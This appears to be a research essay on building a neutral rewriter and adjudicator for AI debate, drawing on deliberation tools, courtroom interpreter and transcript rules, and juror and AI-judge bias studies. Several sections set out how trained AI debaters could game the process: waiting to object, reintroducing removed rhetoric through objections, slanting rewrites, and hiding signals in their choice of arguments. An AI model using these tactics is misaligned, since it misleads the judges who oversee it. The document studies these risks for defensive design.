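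Approval is also a poor test of fidelity, because reading the statement changed people's minds. Participants reported in 30.1% of rounds that their view had moved closer to the group's. In 66.6% of rounds they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. That is a success for a mediator, but someone who has come round to a statement will approve of it even where it departs from what they wrote. A debater might likewise approve of a rendering because it makes the argument better than the original turn did, even though that makes it a misrendering.

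Others have criticised the reliance on approval. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) concludes from earlier critiques of such systems that participants must also be able to trace and contest how a system represents their contributions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls for evaluations that measure the quality of deliberation instead of user satisfaction.

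Several of the machine's developers suggest a partial remedy in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They propose showing participants the reward model's predictions about them. Participants could then correct wrong predictions before these affect the text, but they would still be correcting predicted preferences.

### How often people find themselves misrepresented

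No published study appears to report how often people find that an AI summary misrepresents their contribution to a deliberation, though two come fairly close.

For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 people in the United States each wrote an opinion on a public question and then rated how well an AI summary of other people's answers represented it. A low rating could simply mean that nobody else had expressed that view. The researchers then trained a small model on the ratings and used it to score summaries against opinions that the summarising model had read. On a question about tariffs, summaries scored up to 0.08 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for people who thought their opinion differed from most Americans' than for everyone else. On an open-ended question about how AI changes life, the gap was about 0.02.

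The same study gives a reason for caution about using a separate model as adjudicator. When the researchers asked general-purpose language models to make the same ratings, the correlation with people's own ratings never exceeded 0.4. Ruling on one named passage is easier than rating a whole summary, and newer models may do better, but a model's opinion that a text represents someone is still weak evidence that the person would agree.

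The other study does concern people correcting an AI's account of their views. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews a user, writes opinions on the user's behalf and takes part in deliberations while the user is away. Users can edit these opinions or tell the agent what to change. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one.

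The other 83 were not necessarily satisfied. Users weren't present when the agent wrote, and many may never have read the result. The opinions also seem to have reflected the model more than the person. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote unprompted began with the same phrase about technical safety governance. A right to correct the text does little good if nobody reads it. Debaters should check more carefully than ordinary users, because a misrendering can make them lose the debate.

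Some users did tell their agents what was wrong, in 15 critiques across 12 exchanges. Nine exchanges ended with the user saving a new version and three with the user giving up. These figures can't give an error rate, because about half the critiques followed an email that pointed users to the opinions most likely to misrepresent them. The complaints fell into three groups.

| Complaint | Example from Habermolt | Would it be a valid objection in a debate? |
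|---|---|---|
| The claim is too strong | The user changed AI as "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure | Yes, if the original turn made the weaker claim |
| A position is missing | The user wanted support for open-source models, with delayed release, alongside proprietary ones | Only if the original turn included it |
| The style is wrong | The user couldn't understand the expert prose | No, unless the wording hides or changes the meaning |

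The site's instructions probably caused some of the overstatement, because they required the agent to open with a clear claim and forbade words such as "however". An instruction to write plainly could easily have the same effect if a debate rewriter cuts qualifications as clutter.

Corrections didn't always work. One user objected that central planning had failed in the USSR. The agent's new version conceded the point but kept its original conclusion in favour of world government, and the user abandoned the exchange. In 2 of the 9 successful exchanges, users made substantial edits by hand, including whole qualifying sentences. An adjudicator that sustains an objection should therefore also check the corrected passage, or let the objecting debater propose exact wording and check that instead.

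Low and colleagues point out that the site can't tell whether a user is correcting the agent or has changed their mind, and they suggest asking the user. A debater would have a reason to give the wrong answer, but the adjudicator can instead check each rendering against the debater's written original.

### If each participant gained from a slanted revision

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments were not rewarded for defeating each other. In the follow-up paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes people state their opinions sincerely, and that those who don't could skew the result. They add that some participants might learn to manipulate the system through repeated use. Debaters in training would have more chances to learn this, since they would go through far more rounds than any citizen.

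Suppose the two debaters in the drug example used the same loop to settle the wording of A's claim, and the system offered them a faithful version, a strengthened version that drops the age limit, and a weakened version in which the drug "may have reduced deaths". If both debaters expect the judge to believe whatever the rendering claims, A ranks the strengthened version first and the weakened one last, and B ranks them in the opposite order. The debaters then disagree about every pair of versions, so the Schulze method produces a three-way tie that something other than the votes has to break. The votes also contain no information about fidelity, because A and B would have ranked the three versions the same way whatever A had originally written.

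Relying on agreement between the debaters isn't safe either. If each expects the strengthened claim to help its own side, both will vote for it over the faithful version. Requiring the opponent's consent to a correction has the same weakness, since B might consent to a false version that is easy to attack.

The written critiques would invite debaters to exaggerate. A rewriter might, for example, score the strength of a claim from 0 to 10 and settle disputes by averaging what the debaters ask for. If the original claim is a 7, and A asks for 10 and B asks for 0, the rendering comes out at 5, as it would if the original were a 3. The Habermas Machine doesn't average requests, but it does let criticism pull the text towards the critic, which is the purpose in a deliberation. Its rankings limit one kind of exaggeration, because a participant can't gain votes by claiming to hate a statement, but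 nothing similar limits what people write in their critiques.

Habermolt provides a little evidence that competition need not ruin a text. Its agents both write candidate group statements and rank them, and the designers worried that agents would write to win. But when two AI judges compared ten ways of producing a statement across ten deliberations, this method ranked as the most representative. The agents were told to find common ground and were not rewarded for winning, however, so their situation was very different from that of trained debaters.

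A debate could keep the written critiques but replace the vote with an adjudicator who has no stake in the debate and rules on each passage regardless of which version the debaters prefer. That would remove most of what debaters gain by exaggerating.

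## Court practice: disputed interpretation and corrected testimony

When a witness in a United States court testifies in a language other than English, an interpreter restates each answer for the jury. The lawyers may claim that the interpreter made a mistake. The trial judge rules on that claim, while the jury decides the case. The interpreter corresponds to the rewriter in a debate, the trial judge to the neutral adjudicator, and the jury to the judge of the debate.

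A court interpreter has a stricter duty than a rewriter would. The U.S. Courts' *Standards for Performance and Professional Responsibility for Contract Court Interpreters* require interpreters to keep the speaker's level of language and to alter, omit or add nothing. If a witness boasts, the interpreter must include the boast. A rewriter has to remove the boast but keep any evidence that came with it, which leaves more room for honest disagreement about whether it did so correctly.

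### Who may challenge an interpreter, and who rules

*Interpreters in Federal and New York State Courts* (2025), by the Advisory Group to the New York State-Federal Judicial Council, recommends that parties challenge an interpretation immediately. The trial judge hears the challenge at sidebar, a conversation at the bench that neither the jury nor the witness hears, and lets the interpreter speak before ruling. The challenging party has to show that the interpretation was wrong.

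The *Judges' Guide to Standards for Interpreted Proceedings*, a chapter in a set of model guides for state courts, describes the process in more detail.

1. Anyone who suspects an error, whether a lawyer, the trial judge or another officer of the court, raises it at the earliest convenient moment. If the witness is still testifying, this should happen before the witness leaves.
2. The trial judge decides whether the alleged error is substantial or could prejudice the case. If it is neither, the process ends here.
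3. The interpreter reconsiders the passage.
4. If that doesn't settle the matter, the trial judge consults other interpreters or language experts. In extreme cases, each side may put forward its own expert.
5. The trial judge decides on the correct interpretation. If it differs from the original one, the court amends the record and tells the jury.

Interpreters must also report any errors that they notice themselves.

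This order would suit a debate well because the interpreter gets the first chance to fix the problem but doesn't have the final say. If A pointed out that the rendering had lost "in patients over 65", the rewriter could restore the words at once, and the adjudicator would see only the objections that the rewriter disputed. Step 2 would dispose of complaints about "a trial" versus "the trial" when the debaters had mentioned only one trial.

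In a case from the D.C. Courts, the defence claimed that an interpreter was speaking Mandarin while the main complaining witness answered in Cantonese. With the jury out of the room, the trial judge questioned those involved and found that the interpretation was accurate. The jury therefore didn't have to hear an unfounded accusation against the interpreter.

Lawyers often have trouble challenging an interpretation. According to the Pro Bono Desk Manual's *6.2.6 Challenging Interpreter Competence*, anyone can notice an interpreter who mumbles or offers opinions, but a lawyer who isn't fully bilingual may miss a wrong translation. Court reporters take down only the English, so nobody can check the interpretation later unless someone recorded the original speech. Debaters have neither problem because they have both the original and the rewrite in writing.

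### Why the jury doesn't hear the argument

*Rule 103*(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the court, as far as practicable, to run a jury trial so that inadmissible evidence "is not suggested to the jury by any means." The rule covers any dispute over what the jury may hear, though it doesn't mention interpreters. The treatise section *§ 6.10 Hearings Out of the Jury's Presence* explains that excluding evidence can be pointless if a lawyer describes it to the jury while arguing over whether to exclude it.

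The same is true of a disputed rendering. If debater A complains in front of the judge that the rewriter removed "nobody serious disputes this", the judge sees the phrase, as A wanted, even if the adjudicator rejects the objection.

A witness who hears the lawyers argue over a word learns why it matters and can adjust the next answer, which is another reason to keep the witness away during the argument. Cross-examining a frozen copy of a debater protects against the same kind of adjustment.

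In a trial, jurors have usually heard the wrong version of the testimony by the time anyone objects, so the court has to tell them about the correction. In a debate, the judge can wait for the corrected rendering and need not know that anyone objected.

### Jurors who understand the original

Some jurors speak the witness's language and hear both the original testimony and the interpretation. The Ninth Circuit's *2.9 Foreign Language Testimony*, a model instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, tells them to accept the interpreter's translation and disregard any different meaning. The *Judges' Guide to Standards for Interpreted Proceedings* goes further and tells them to ignore any errors they think the interpreter made.

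The guide acknowledges that this may seem preposterous to some jurors, but explains that the English record is the evidence in the case, that jurors can mishear, and that even trained interpreters can disagree about the same words. The Ninth Circuit's reason is that all jurors should consider the same evidence.

In *Hernández v. New York* (1991), a prosecutor had excluded bilingual jurors from an attempted murder trial. He explained that two of them had looked away and hesitated when he asked whether they would accept the interpreter as the final arbiter of what witnesses said. The defence argued that he was trying to keep Latinos off the jury. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction, accepting that his stated reason was not based on race.

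Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought a court could deal with the problem less drastically. Bilingual jurors could report any disagreement with the translation to the trial judge. He suggested it would be even more effective to let only the interpreter hear the witness, so that the jury heard only the English. A debate with a rewriter works like this second method if the judge never sees the original turns.

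Under an Illinois jury instruction, *2.05. Testimony Through Interpreter* (2016), a juror who suspects an interpreting error is to write a note to the trial judge and say nothing to the other jurors. Florida's instruction, in *In re Standard Jury Instructions in Criminal Cases*, also forbids jurors to share such doubts with each other. In both states, the official translation stands if the court can't resolve the discrepancy.

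A debate judge could have a similar right to ask for a check. If a rendering seemed to contradict itself, the judge could send the passage to the adjudicator without seeing the original. This would catch some errors that both debaters had left alone because each expected to benefit, but would miss errors that read smoothly.

### Giving the jury both versions

A prosecutor who plays a poor recording of a conversation often gives the jury a transcript to follow, and the defence may dispute its accuracy. The leading case is *United States v. Onori* (1976), decided by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South.

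A federal agent had transcribed a taped conversation at Bukky's apartment. The trial judge told the jurors that the tape was the evidence and the transcript would only help them follow who was speaking. The defence lawyer complained that the jurors seemed to be reading the transcript instead of listening. A defence expert, testifying without the jury present, then said the transcript contained more than fifty errors.

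The trial judge offered to let the expert testify before the jury if both sides' transcripts went to the jurors. The defence refused because it considered the government's version highly prejudicial. Onori and Bukky were convicted and appealed.

The Fifth Circuit upheld the convictions and set out a procedure for later trials. The parties should first try to agree on a single transcript. If they can't, the jury may receive both versions, and the trial judge doesn't need to decide which is accurate. The court suggested several ways to present them:

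- one transcript that gives both versions of the disputed passages;
- two full transcripts, with an explanation of why they differ;
- the recording played twice, once with each transcript.

Each side may offer evidence for its own transcript. If the defendant asks, the trial judge must tell the jurors that they needn't accept either one. The court compared the disagreement to a dispute between handwriting experts over a signature, which juries routinely settle.

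It also criticised the trial judge's original instruction that jurors use the transcript to identify speakers, because this implied that the transcript's identifications were correct. A rendering could mislead in the same way, since a debate judge who knows a neutral model wrote it may not think to question it.

Two years later, in the Fifth Circuit's *U.S. v. Wilson* (1978), the defendants argued that a recording was too unclear for anyone to transcribe accurately. They had neither challenged specific passages nor prepared their own transcript. The court had listened to the tape and found much of it clear, so it held that they couldn't complain on appeal when they hadn't used their opportunity to do either. This is a good rule for debates too, because a general complaint that the rendering is unfair gives the adjudicator nothing to check.

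The two approaches differ mainly in who has to resolve the dispute.

| | Challenge to an interpreter | Disputed transcript of an English recording |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which version is right | The trial judge | The jury |
| What the jury receives | One official version | Both versions and the recording |
| What the jury learns about the dispute | That the court corrected something, if it did | Which passages the sides dispute, and often why |
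| What makes it work | A competent adjudicator | Jurors who can check both versions against the original |

### Why both versions would be a poor default for debate

Jurors who speak English can check competing transcripts of an English tape by listening to it. The judge of a debate could check competing versions of a turn only by reading the original, with all its rhetoric. If the debaters wrote those versions, they could bring in rhetoric too.

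If the original were withheld, the judge would be like a jury with a foreign-language recording. When neither side disputes the translation, the Ninth Circuit's *2.7 Transcript of Recording in Foreign Language* (2017) makes the translation the evidence and requires jurors to accept it. According to the comment on that instruction, telling jurors that the foreign-language tape prevails over the translation would be "nonsensical".

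If the parties dispute the translation, the Ninth Circuit's *2.8 Disputed Transcript of Recording in Foreign Language* (2018) leaves the jury to decide whether it is accurate. Jurors may consider the translator's training, how clear the recording is, and whether the translation is reasonable in light of all the evidence. They may not rely on their own knowledge of the language.

Using all the evidence makes sense in a trial, where the jury wants to know what two people were really discussing, but it is a bad way to test whether a rewrite is faithful in a debate. The judge only has to decide whether A wrote "in patients over 65". A judge who has come to believe that the drug helps all adults will find the version without the age limit more reasonable, so a debater that was winning the main argument would tend to win the disputes over wording too.

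In a 1993 Fifth Circuit case, the transcriber had interpreted "parts" as marijuana, "car titles" as money, and "two for forty-eight" as two kilos for forty-eight thousand dollars. These readings may have been right, but they explain the speakers' code instead of reporting their words. A rewriter would do something similar if it turned A's vague claim that the drug "works" into a claim that it cuts deaths.

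An adjudicator who keeps the dispute from the judge is therefore the better default. If a turn has two possible readings and the rewriter can't express the ambiguity in one sentence, the judge might still receive both versions. The rewriter should then write both itself, in the same plain style, without indicating which debater prefers which.

### When a witness changes the transcript

A deposition is sworn questioning before trial, usually in a lawyer's office, where a court reporter produces a transcript. If the witness or a party asks before the deposition ends, Rule 30(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives the witness 30 days to review the transcript and list any changes "in form or substance", with reasons.

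The word "substance" causes the difficulty. A witness might want to correct a word that the reporter misheard, fix a misstatement, or change a truthful answer because they realised after the deposition that it will lose the case. The rule is unclear about which of these changes a court should accept, and the federal appeals courts disagree.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, takes the permissive view. In *Podell v. Citicorp Diners Club* (1997), it held that judges need not examine whether a witness's reasons for changing an answer are good enough. But the original answer stays in the record and the other side can read it at trial, so a witness who changes a yes to a no has to explain both answers to the jury.

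The Seventh Circuit is stricter. In *Thorn v. Sundstrand Aerospace* (2000), it barred changes that contradict the transcript unless they can plausibly be presented as correcting a transcription error, such as a missing "not". The Ninth Circuit adopted a similar limit in *Hambleton Bros. Lumber v. Balkin Enterprises* (2005), holding that Rule 30(e) allows corrections but not contradictions, and that a witness may not use it merely to create a factual dispute and so avoid summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case without a trial.

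Courts are weighing the risk that a strict rule will hold witnesses to honest mistakes against the risk that a permissive one will let them rewrite their evidence once they know how the other side will use it. The Second Circuit accepts the second risk because the jury can see the change and draw its own conclusions.

Rule 30(e) covers both recording errors and changes in testimony, but a debate can separate them because the original turn shows whether the rewriter made the error. If A wrote "all adult patients" and objects that the rendering should say "patients over 65", the adjudicator should reject the objection even if the new claim is true. A can change its position in its next turn, where B can point out the change. This applies the Seventh Circuit's approach to the rendering and the Second Circuit's approach to the debate, since A can revise its claim but can't erase the original.

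### Corrections after the reply

The timing of objections is harder to handle. Suppose A did write "in patients over 65", the rewriter dropped it, and A said nothing because the broader claim looked stronger. B then spends most of its reply showing that the trial reported this figure only for older patients, and A objects to the rendering. The objection is valid, but A waited to see whether the error would help it, and sustaining the objection makes B's reply look like an attack on something A never claimed.

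Something like this happened in *United States v. Edward Carter and Odessa Slater* (1965). A defence lawyer told the jury in his closing argument that a narcotics agent's testimony conflicted with a detective's. He relied on a transcript in which the detective named "Bob" as one of the people who got into a car. When the trial judge said he would tell the jury of a correction, the lawyer asked for a mistrial. The judge refused but gave him more time to address the jury. On appeal, the Second Circuit rejected the claim that the judge lacked the power to make the correction.

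B should get the same kind of remedy. If the adjudicator sustains a late objection from A, B should be able to rewrite any part of its reply that relied on the error. This would remove most of what A gains by waiting, because B's wasted effort would no longer count against B.

Courts also discourage waiting by refusing to hear late complaints. The California Courts of Appeal (2015) rejected a complaint about an interpreter because the defendant hadn't objected at trial. The rule lets the trial court correct errors and prevents "gamesmanship by the defense", such as saving an error for appeal.

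A debate could also set a deadline, perhaps requiring objections before B writes its reply. But a strict deadline would harm the judge as well as the debater that missed it, because the judge would read a false rendering. Some errors also become important only later. If the rewriter changes "the trial" to "a trial", for example, the change may not matter until B mentions a second trial. Subsection (e) of *Rule 103* allows a court to notice a plain error that affects a substantial right even if nobody objected properly. An adjudicator could likewise correct an obvious misrendering at any point and apply the deadline only to disputes over nuance.

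### How well people disregard what they have heard

If rhetoric reaches the judge, the simplest remedy is an instruction to ignore it. Courts rely heavily on such instructions. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Castro-Velasquez*, the jurors had heard an interpreter ask the defendant questions in his own language. The appeals court found no harm, partly because the trial judge had told the jurors to consider only the English.

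*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with a total of 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and instructions to disregard it didn't reliably remove the effect. Participants complied better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

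The meta-analysis also found that evidence had more influence when a lawyer contested it and the trial judge then admitted it. An objection can therefore draw attention to what it attacks. In a debate, B could lose ground by objecting in front of the judge to a faithful rendering of A's best evidence. A could also object to the rendering of its own best claim, expecting the objection to fail, so that the judge would read the claim again.

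Whether jurors disregard excluded evidence seems to depend on why the judge excluded it. In *Inadmissible Testimony, Instructions to Disregard, and the Jury* (1997), Kassin and Sommers gave mock jurors a murder case that included a recorded confession. The jurors mostly disregarded the confession when the judge excluded it because the tape was barely audible. They were more likely to convict when the judge excluded it because the police had recorded it illegally. An illegally recorded confession can still be true, so jurors who want the right verdict have a reason to use it.

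This result is mildly encouraging for debate, because the rewriter removes "nobody serious disputes this" for being uninformative. A judge who understood that reason might find the phrase easier to ignore. The experiments tested facts such as confessions, though, and rhetoric may work differently. People know when they have heard a confession, so they can leave it out of their reasoning, but they may not notice that a confident tone has influenced them.

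Legal scholars offer other explanations for why instructions fail. Jurors may resent being told what not to consider, or may not understand the instruction. They also build the evidence into a story, and a fact that fits the story is hard to disregard later. A debate judge could have this last problem even if the instruction were clear and caused no resentment.

Inadmissible information can influence professional judges too. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski gave judges hypothetical cases. Several kinds of inadmissible information, including conversations between lawyer and client, affected the judges' decisions even when they had ruled it out themselves. The judges were able to ignore some other kinds, such as a confession that the police obtained by violating the right to a lawyer. This is a strong reason not to let the judge of a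 debate also rule on objections, since a judge who excludes a phrase may still be influenced by it.

AI judges may have a similar weakness. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi, Chen and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to simple arithmetic problems, and the models solved far fewer of them. Telling the models they could ignore irrelevant information only partly solved the problem. Those models are now very old, and they were tested on arithmetic rather than debate, so current judges may do much better.

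With an AI judge, the developer has a better remedy than an instruction to disregard the offending passage. The developer can delete the passage and run a fresh copy of the judge on the clean transcript. The equivalent in court is a new trial with a new jury, which is so expensive that trial judges have a strong incentive to trust an instruction instead. With a human judge in a debate, the developer could bring in another person, but this would take up that person's time.

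### Where the comparison with courts fails

A sidebar keeps the jury waiting and takes several lawyers' time, so a trial judge can reasonably let small errors pass. A model can compare two short passages with little compute, so a debate can check errors that a court would ignore.

Debaters would also object far more often than lawyers, who might challenge an interpreter a few times in a career. Training would reinforce any habit of objecting that won a debater slightly more debates, so debaters could learn to routinely exploit a loophole too small for a lawyer to notice.

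People in court also have reasons to be honest that are unrelated to winning the case. Interpreters swear to interpret accurately and become officers of the court. Witnesses who lie under oath can go to prison, and lawyers who make claims in bad faith risk professional discipline. According to the Advisory Group to the New York State-Federal Judicial Council, a bilingual lawyer who notices an error may have an ethical duty to report it. An AI debater has no career or licence to lose, and unless its training includes rewards and penalties for something besides winning, it has no reason to report an error that helps it.

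Interpreters' oaths and qualifications are another reason to require the challenger to prove the mistake. Federal certification for Spanish interpreters requires a written and an oral exam, and according to the *Judges' Guide to Standards for Interpreted Proceedings*, courts should presume that an interpreter is reliable. A rewriter should be presumed reliable only if its error rate is low.

Suppose, for example, that debaters file 1,000 objections, of which 50 are valid, and the adjudicator rules correctly 90% of the time. It would sustain 45 valid objections and 95 invalid ones, so about two-thirds of its corrections would change a rendering that was already faithful. If it demanded stronger proof, and therefore sustained only 70% of valid objections and 1% of invalid ones, its wrong rulings would fall from 100 to about 25.

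If 500 of the 1,000 objections are valid, the stricter standard raises the number of wrong rulings from 100 to 155, because the adjudicator now rejects 150 valid objections. A developer would therefore need to know how often objections are valid before deciding how much proof to demand, and could estimate this by having people check a random sample of objections against the original turns. They should also check a sample of passages that drew no objection, since errors that both debaters chose to ignore appear only there.

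## An experiment with detective stories: what rhetoric adds and how objections could bring it back

Keeping objections away from the judge is worthwhile only if their rhetoric would change decisions. The most direct evidence that it would is the detective-story experiment in which Liu and colleagues measured a shift of 8.6 percentage points towards manipulative rhetoric. The experiment also partly separated content from style, so it gives some idea of how much of the shift a rewriter could prevent.

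### Four mysteries and 68 debates

The researchers chose four short mysteries with known culprits. In one, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a cocktail party. Fiona Duncan took it, and the main clue is that her pointed heels leave marks in the carpet. The story also casts suspicion on Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect readers of a mystery website suspected most. The human judges read the debate but not the story.

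Each debate had six turns. The debaters first retold the case without accusing anyone, then each made an argument, and then each wrote a rebuttal. They could interpret the facts of the story but not invent new ones.

A content plan set which facts and conclusions went into each sentence of a turn, and a separate style plan set how the debater expressed them. A debate rewriter has to separate content from style in much the same way.

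For each mystery, a model wrote one plain debate. It then wrote new versions of one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four manipulations, and left the other side's turns unchanged.

- Anchoring picked one fact or interpretation from the opening and kept returning to it as the standard for judging everything else.
- The fallacy versions used one of seven errors of reasoning, such as a straw man or a false dilemma.
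- Jargon described ordinary evidence in legal or forensic terms.
- Verbosity made the argument longer by adding a second supporting reason.

With two sides to manipulate and two versions of each manipulation, this made 17 debates per mystery and 68 in all.

Each participant judged one debate and earned a small bonus for siding with the debater who accused the real culprit. Of the 400 people who finished, the researchers excluded 2 who failed a simple question about the story and 29 who read implausibly fast. That left 369, of whom 72 had read a plain debate and 297 had read a manipulated one.

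### What the 8.6 points measure

Side A always spoke first. The researchers modelled the probability that a judge would choose side A as

log-odds(A) = α + βX,

where X is 1 if side A used the manipulation, −1 if side B used it, and 0 in a plain debate. The shift is half the difference between the model's probabilities for X = 1 and X = −1. It came to 8.6 points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2 (p = .002).

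The raw figures give the same result. Judges chose side A 66.9% of the time when A used the manipulation and 49.7% when B did, and half of that gap is 8.6 points. But they also chose side A in 70.8% of the plain debates, so manipulation by A didn't raise A's share above the plain figure, while manipulation by B cut it by 21 points. This asymmetry may be chance, because a percentage from 72 people could easily be off by ten points. It still matters here because a rewriter is meant to turn a manipulated debate into a plain one, and the experiment measured the difference between manipulated and plain debates less precisely than the difference between the two manipulated versions.

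None of the four manipulations had a significant effect on its own. Each estimate is based on about 75 judges of manipulated debates, and the researchers found no evidence that the effects differed (p = .956).

| Manipulation | Estimated shift (points) | 95% interval | What changed besides the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | Which reason the debater kept returning to |
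| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | How the facts led to the conclusion |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | Nothing, by design |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | An extra reason, with supporting facts |

### How much of the shift a rewriter could prevent

A rewriter couldn't remove the extra reason in a verbose turn, because a debater is entitled to give two reasons instead of one. One participant said side B was more persuasive because it mentioned the colonel's pockets, which offered a better opportunity than the marks in the carpet. Side B was using verbosity in that debate, and the researchers' published list of reasons for this mystery gives the pockets as the additional reason against the colonel. The participant was probably responding to evidence that the verbosity manipulation had added.

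Fallacies cause a similar difficulty. The style plan could change how a debater reasoned from the facts to the conclusion, and a rewriter that repaired a bad inference would be misrendering the turn. With anchoring, the rewriter could delete a phrase like "the central reason remains" but not the repeated reason itself. Jargon is the only one of the four that a rewriter could undo completely, and the interval for its effect is consistent with anything from no benefit to a large one.

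The researchers' method of selecting debates also complicates the result. Six AI judges read every manipulated debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they had the model write another. Results varied a good deal between versions. In a mystery about a stolen trophy, five of the six AI judges were correct in the plain debate. When jargon supported the wrong side, four were correct with one version and none with another.

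Training would also select for rhetoric that works, so this screening isn't unrealistic. But the plain debates didn't have to pass it, and some manipulated versions may have passed because the model happened to write a better argument, which would have persuaded people in any style.

The opponents couldn't respond to the rhetoric either, because they answered a fixed summary of the other side's claim rather than its actual words. An ordinary debater could point out a fallacy or translate the jargon, which might make the shift smaller.

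With only four mysteries, it is hard to know how far the result generalises. The interval comes from resampling the participants, so it doesn't account for how much the effect might vary with other stories. Accuracy ranged from 29% in one mystery to 72% in another.

Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, which a rewriter couldn't change. However, that side always spoke first in the same two mysteries and second in the other two, so judges may have done better only because the first two were easier.

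The experiment is good evidence that the selection and presentation of arguments can sway human judges even when the facts of the case stay the same. It doesn't measure how much a neutral rewriter would help. The benefit could be much smaller than 8.6 points, or larger if trained debaters find more persuasive rhetoric than these prompts produced.

### Whether rewriting removes style bias from AI judges

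Experiments with AI judges come closer to testing a rewriter, although none of these used debates. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had five models compare pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold type. Each model's bias score was the share of pairs in which it preferred markdown minus the share in which it preferred plain prose.

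Four of the models scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and GPT-4o scored 0.10. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time, so most of the models preferred markdown far more than any gain in readability would justify. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are now well behind the best, and newer ones may be less biased.

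Soumik recommends converting answers to a single format before judging but didn't test this. Converting them would stop a judge from preferring one format to another, but the judge might still respond to other differences in style.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the Surface* that rewriting did reduce a different bias, the tendency of AI judges to prefer their own answers to those of other models. They measured this self-preference by comparing how often a judge chose its own answers with how often a panel of other models chose them. When another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote both competing answers in the same "attractive" style, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 3.3 to 1.4.

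A shared style therefore removed about three-fifths of the bias in both cases. The rest may have come from traces of the original style or from the content, which each judge would still have found familiar. Since the shared style was attractive rather than plain, the result is better evidence for using a uniform style than for using a neutral one.

The student mathematics answers in *RealMath-Eval* suggest that a uniform style is less useful when the judge can't follow the reasoning. Only two of the rewritten answers received exactly the expert's mark. The few marks that improved might have improved on a second attempt without rewriting, because the researchers had chosen answers that the judge had already marked incorrectly. They didn't test whether rewriting would make any correct marks wrong.

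### Five ways an objection could return the rhetoric

In the drug debate, the rewriter correctly removed A's claim that "nobody serious disputes this". If the judge can see A's objections, A has several ways to put the claim back.

1. A quotes it, by objecting that the rewriter dropped "nobody serious disputes this".
2. A describes it, by objecting that the rendering hides how settled the finding is. The judge learns much the same thing without reading the original phrase.
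3. A draws attention to the passage. It may have a valid but minor objection, such as the loss of "about", that makes the judge reread A's best evidence. Anchoring worked through similar repetition.
4. A puts the rhetoric into the correction. It might propose, "The trial established beyond doubt that the drug cut deaths by about a third in patients over 65." This restores the age limit but adds a confidence that the evidence may not support.
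5. A relies on the fact that it objected. A judge who learns only that the adjudicator sustained an objection from A may suppose that A's original argument was stronger than the text, or that the rewriter is treating A unfairly.

Blocking quotations would close only the first of these paths. Telling the judge to disregard what an objection revealed would be unreliable, as the research on jurors found.

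The opponent can use the same paths. B might object that the rendering conceals A's arrogance, hoping the judge will hold that arrogance against A. A little evidence suggests this could work. In the detective debates, 88 of the 297 judges who read a manipulated debate could afterwards identify the side that had used the manipulation. These judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, while the other judges had chosen it 63% of the time (p = .014).

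This is only a correlation, and people who had already rejected a side may have been quicker to call it biased. The judges who identified the manipulated side were also no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). Even among people who read a plain debate, 49% reported bias, compared with 55% of those who read a manipulated one. Exposing the rhetoric so that judges can discount it is therefore not a dependable alternative to removing it.

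### Measuring the leak in bits

A measure of how much rhetoric gets through helps in comparing ways of handling objections. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) develops one for a related problem. A debater can argue honestly for the right answer and still use its choice of arguments to convey something else. In the paper's example, a debater asked whether a bridge is unsafe shows that it is, but picks evidence that also suggests the owner neglected maintenance, which nobody asked the judge to consider.

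They measure this by how much the judge's view of the debate reveals about the hidden message, beyond what the question already revealed. The same formula can describe the leak if R is the rhetoric that the rewriter removed, N is the faithful neutral text, and V is whatever else the judge sees because of the objections:

Leak = I(R; V | N) = H(R | N) − H(R | N, V).

I is the conditional mutual information, and H is uncertainty measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a question with two equally likely answers. The first term, H(R | N), is a reader's uncertainty about the removed rhetoric after seeing only the neutral text. The second is their uncertainty after also seeing V. If V gives no further clue to the rhetoric, the two terms are equal and the leak is zero.

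N includes everything that a faithful rewriter would have kept, such as "in patients over 65". Restoring that age limit is therefore a leak only if a phrase like "established beyond doubt" comes back with it.

The measure counts the information available to the judge, whether or not the judge notices or understands it. A human judge reading one debate would probably miss a subtle signal, but an AI judge trained alongside the debaters might learn to read it.

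Small disclosures can also add up. In the mathematical model that Holland and colleagues studied, a debater makes many numerical claims and can bias each one slightly to signal a hidden fact. No single bias is large enough for the opponent to prove, so the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. Anyone who sees the whole debate can combine the biases, and learns more about the hidden fact as the number of rounds grows, until little is left to learn.

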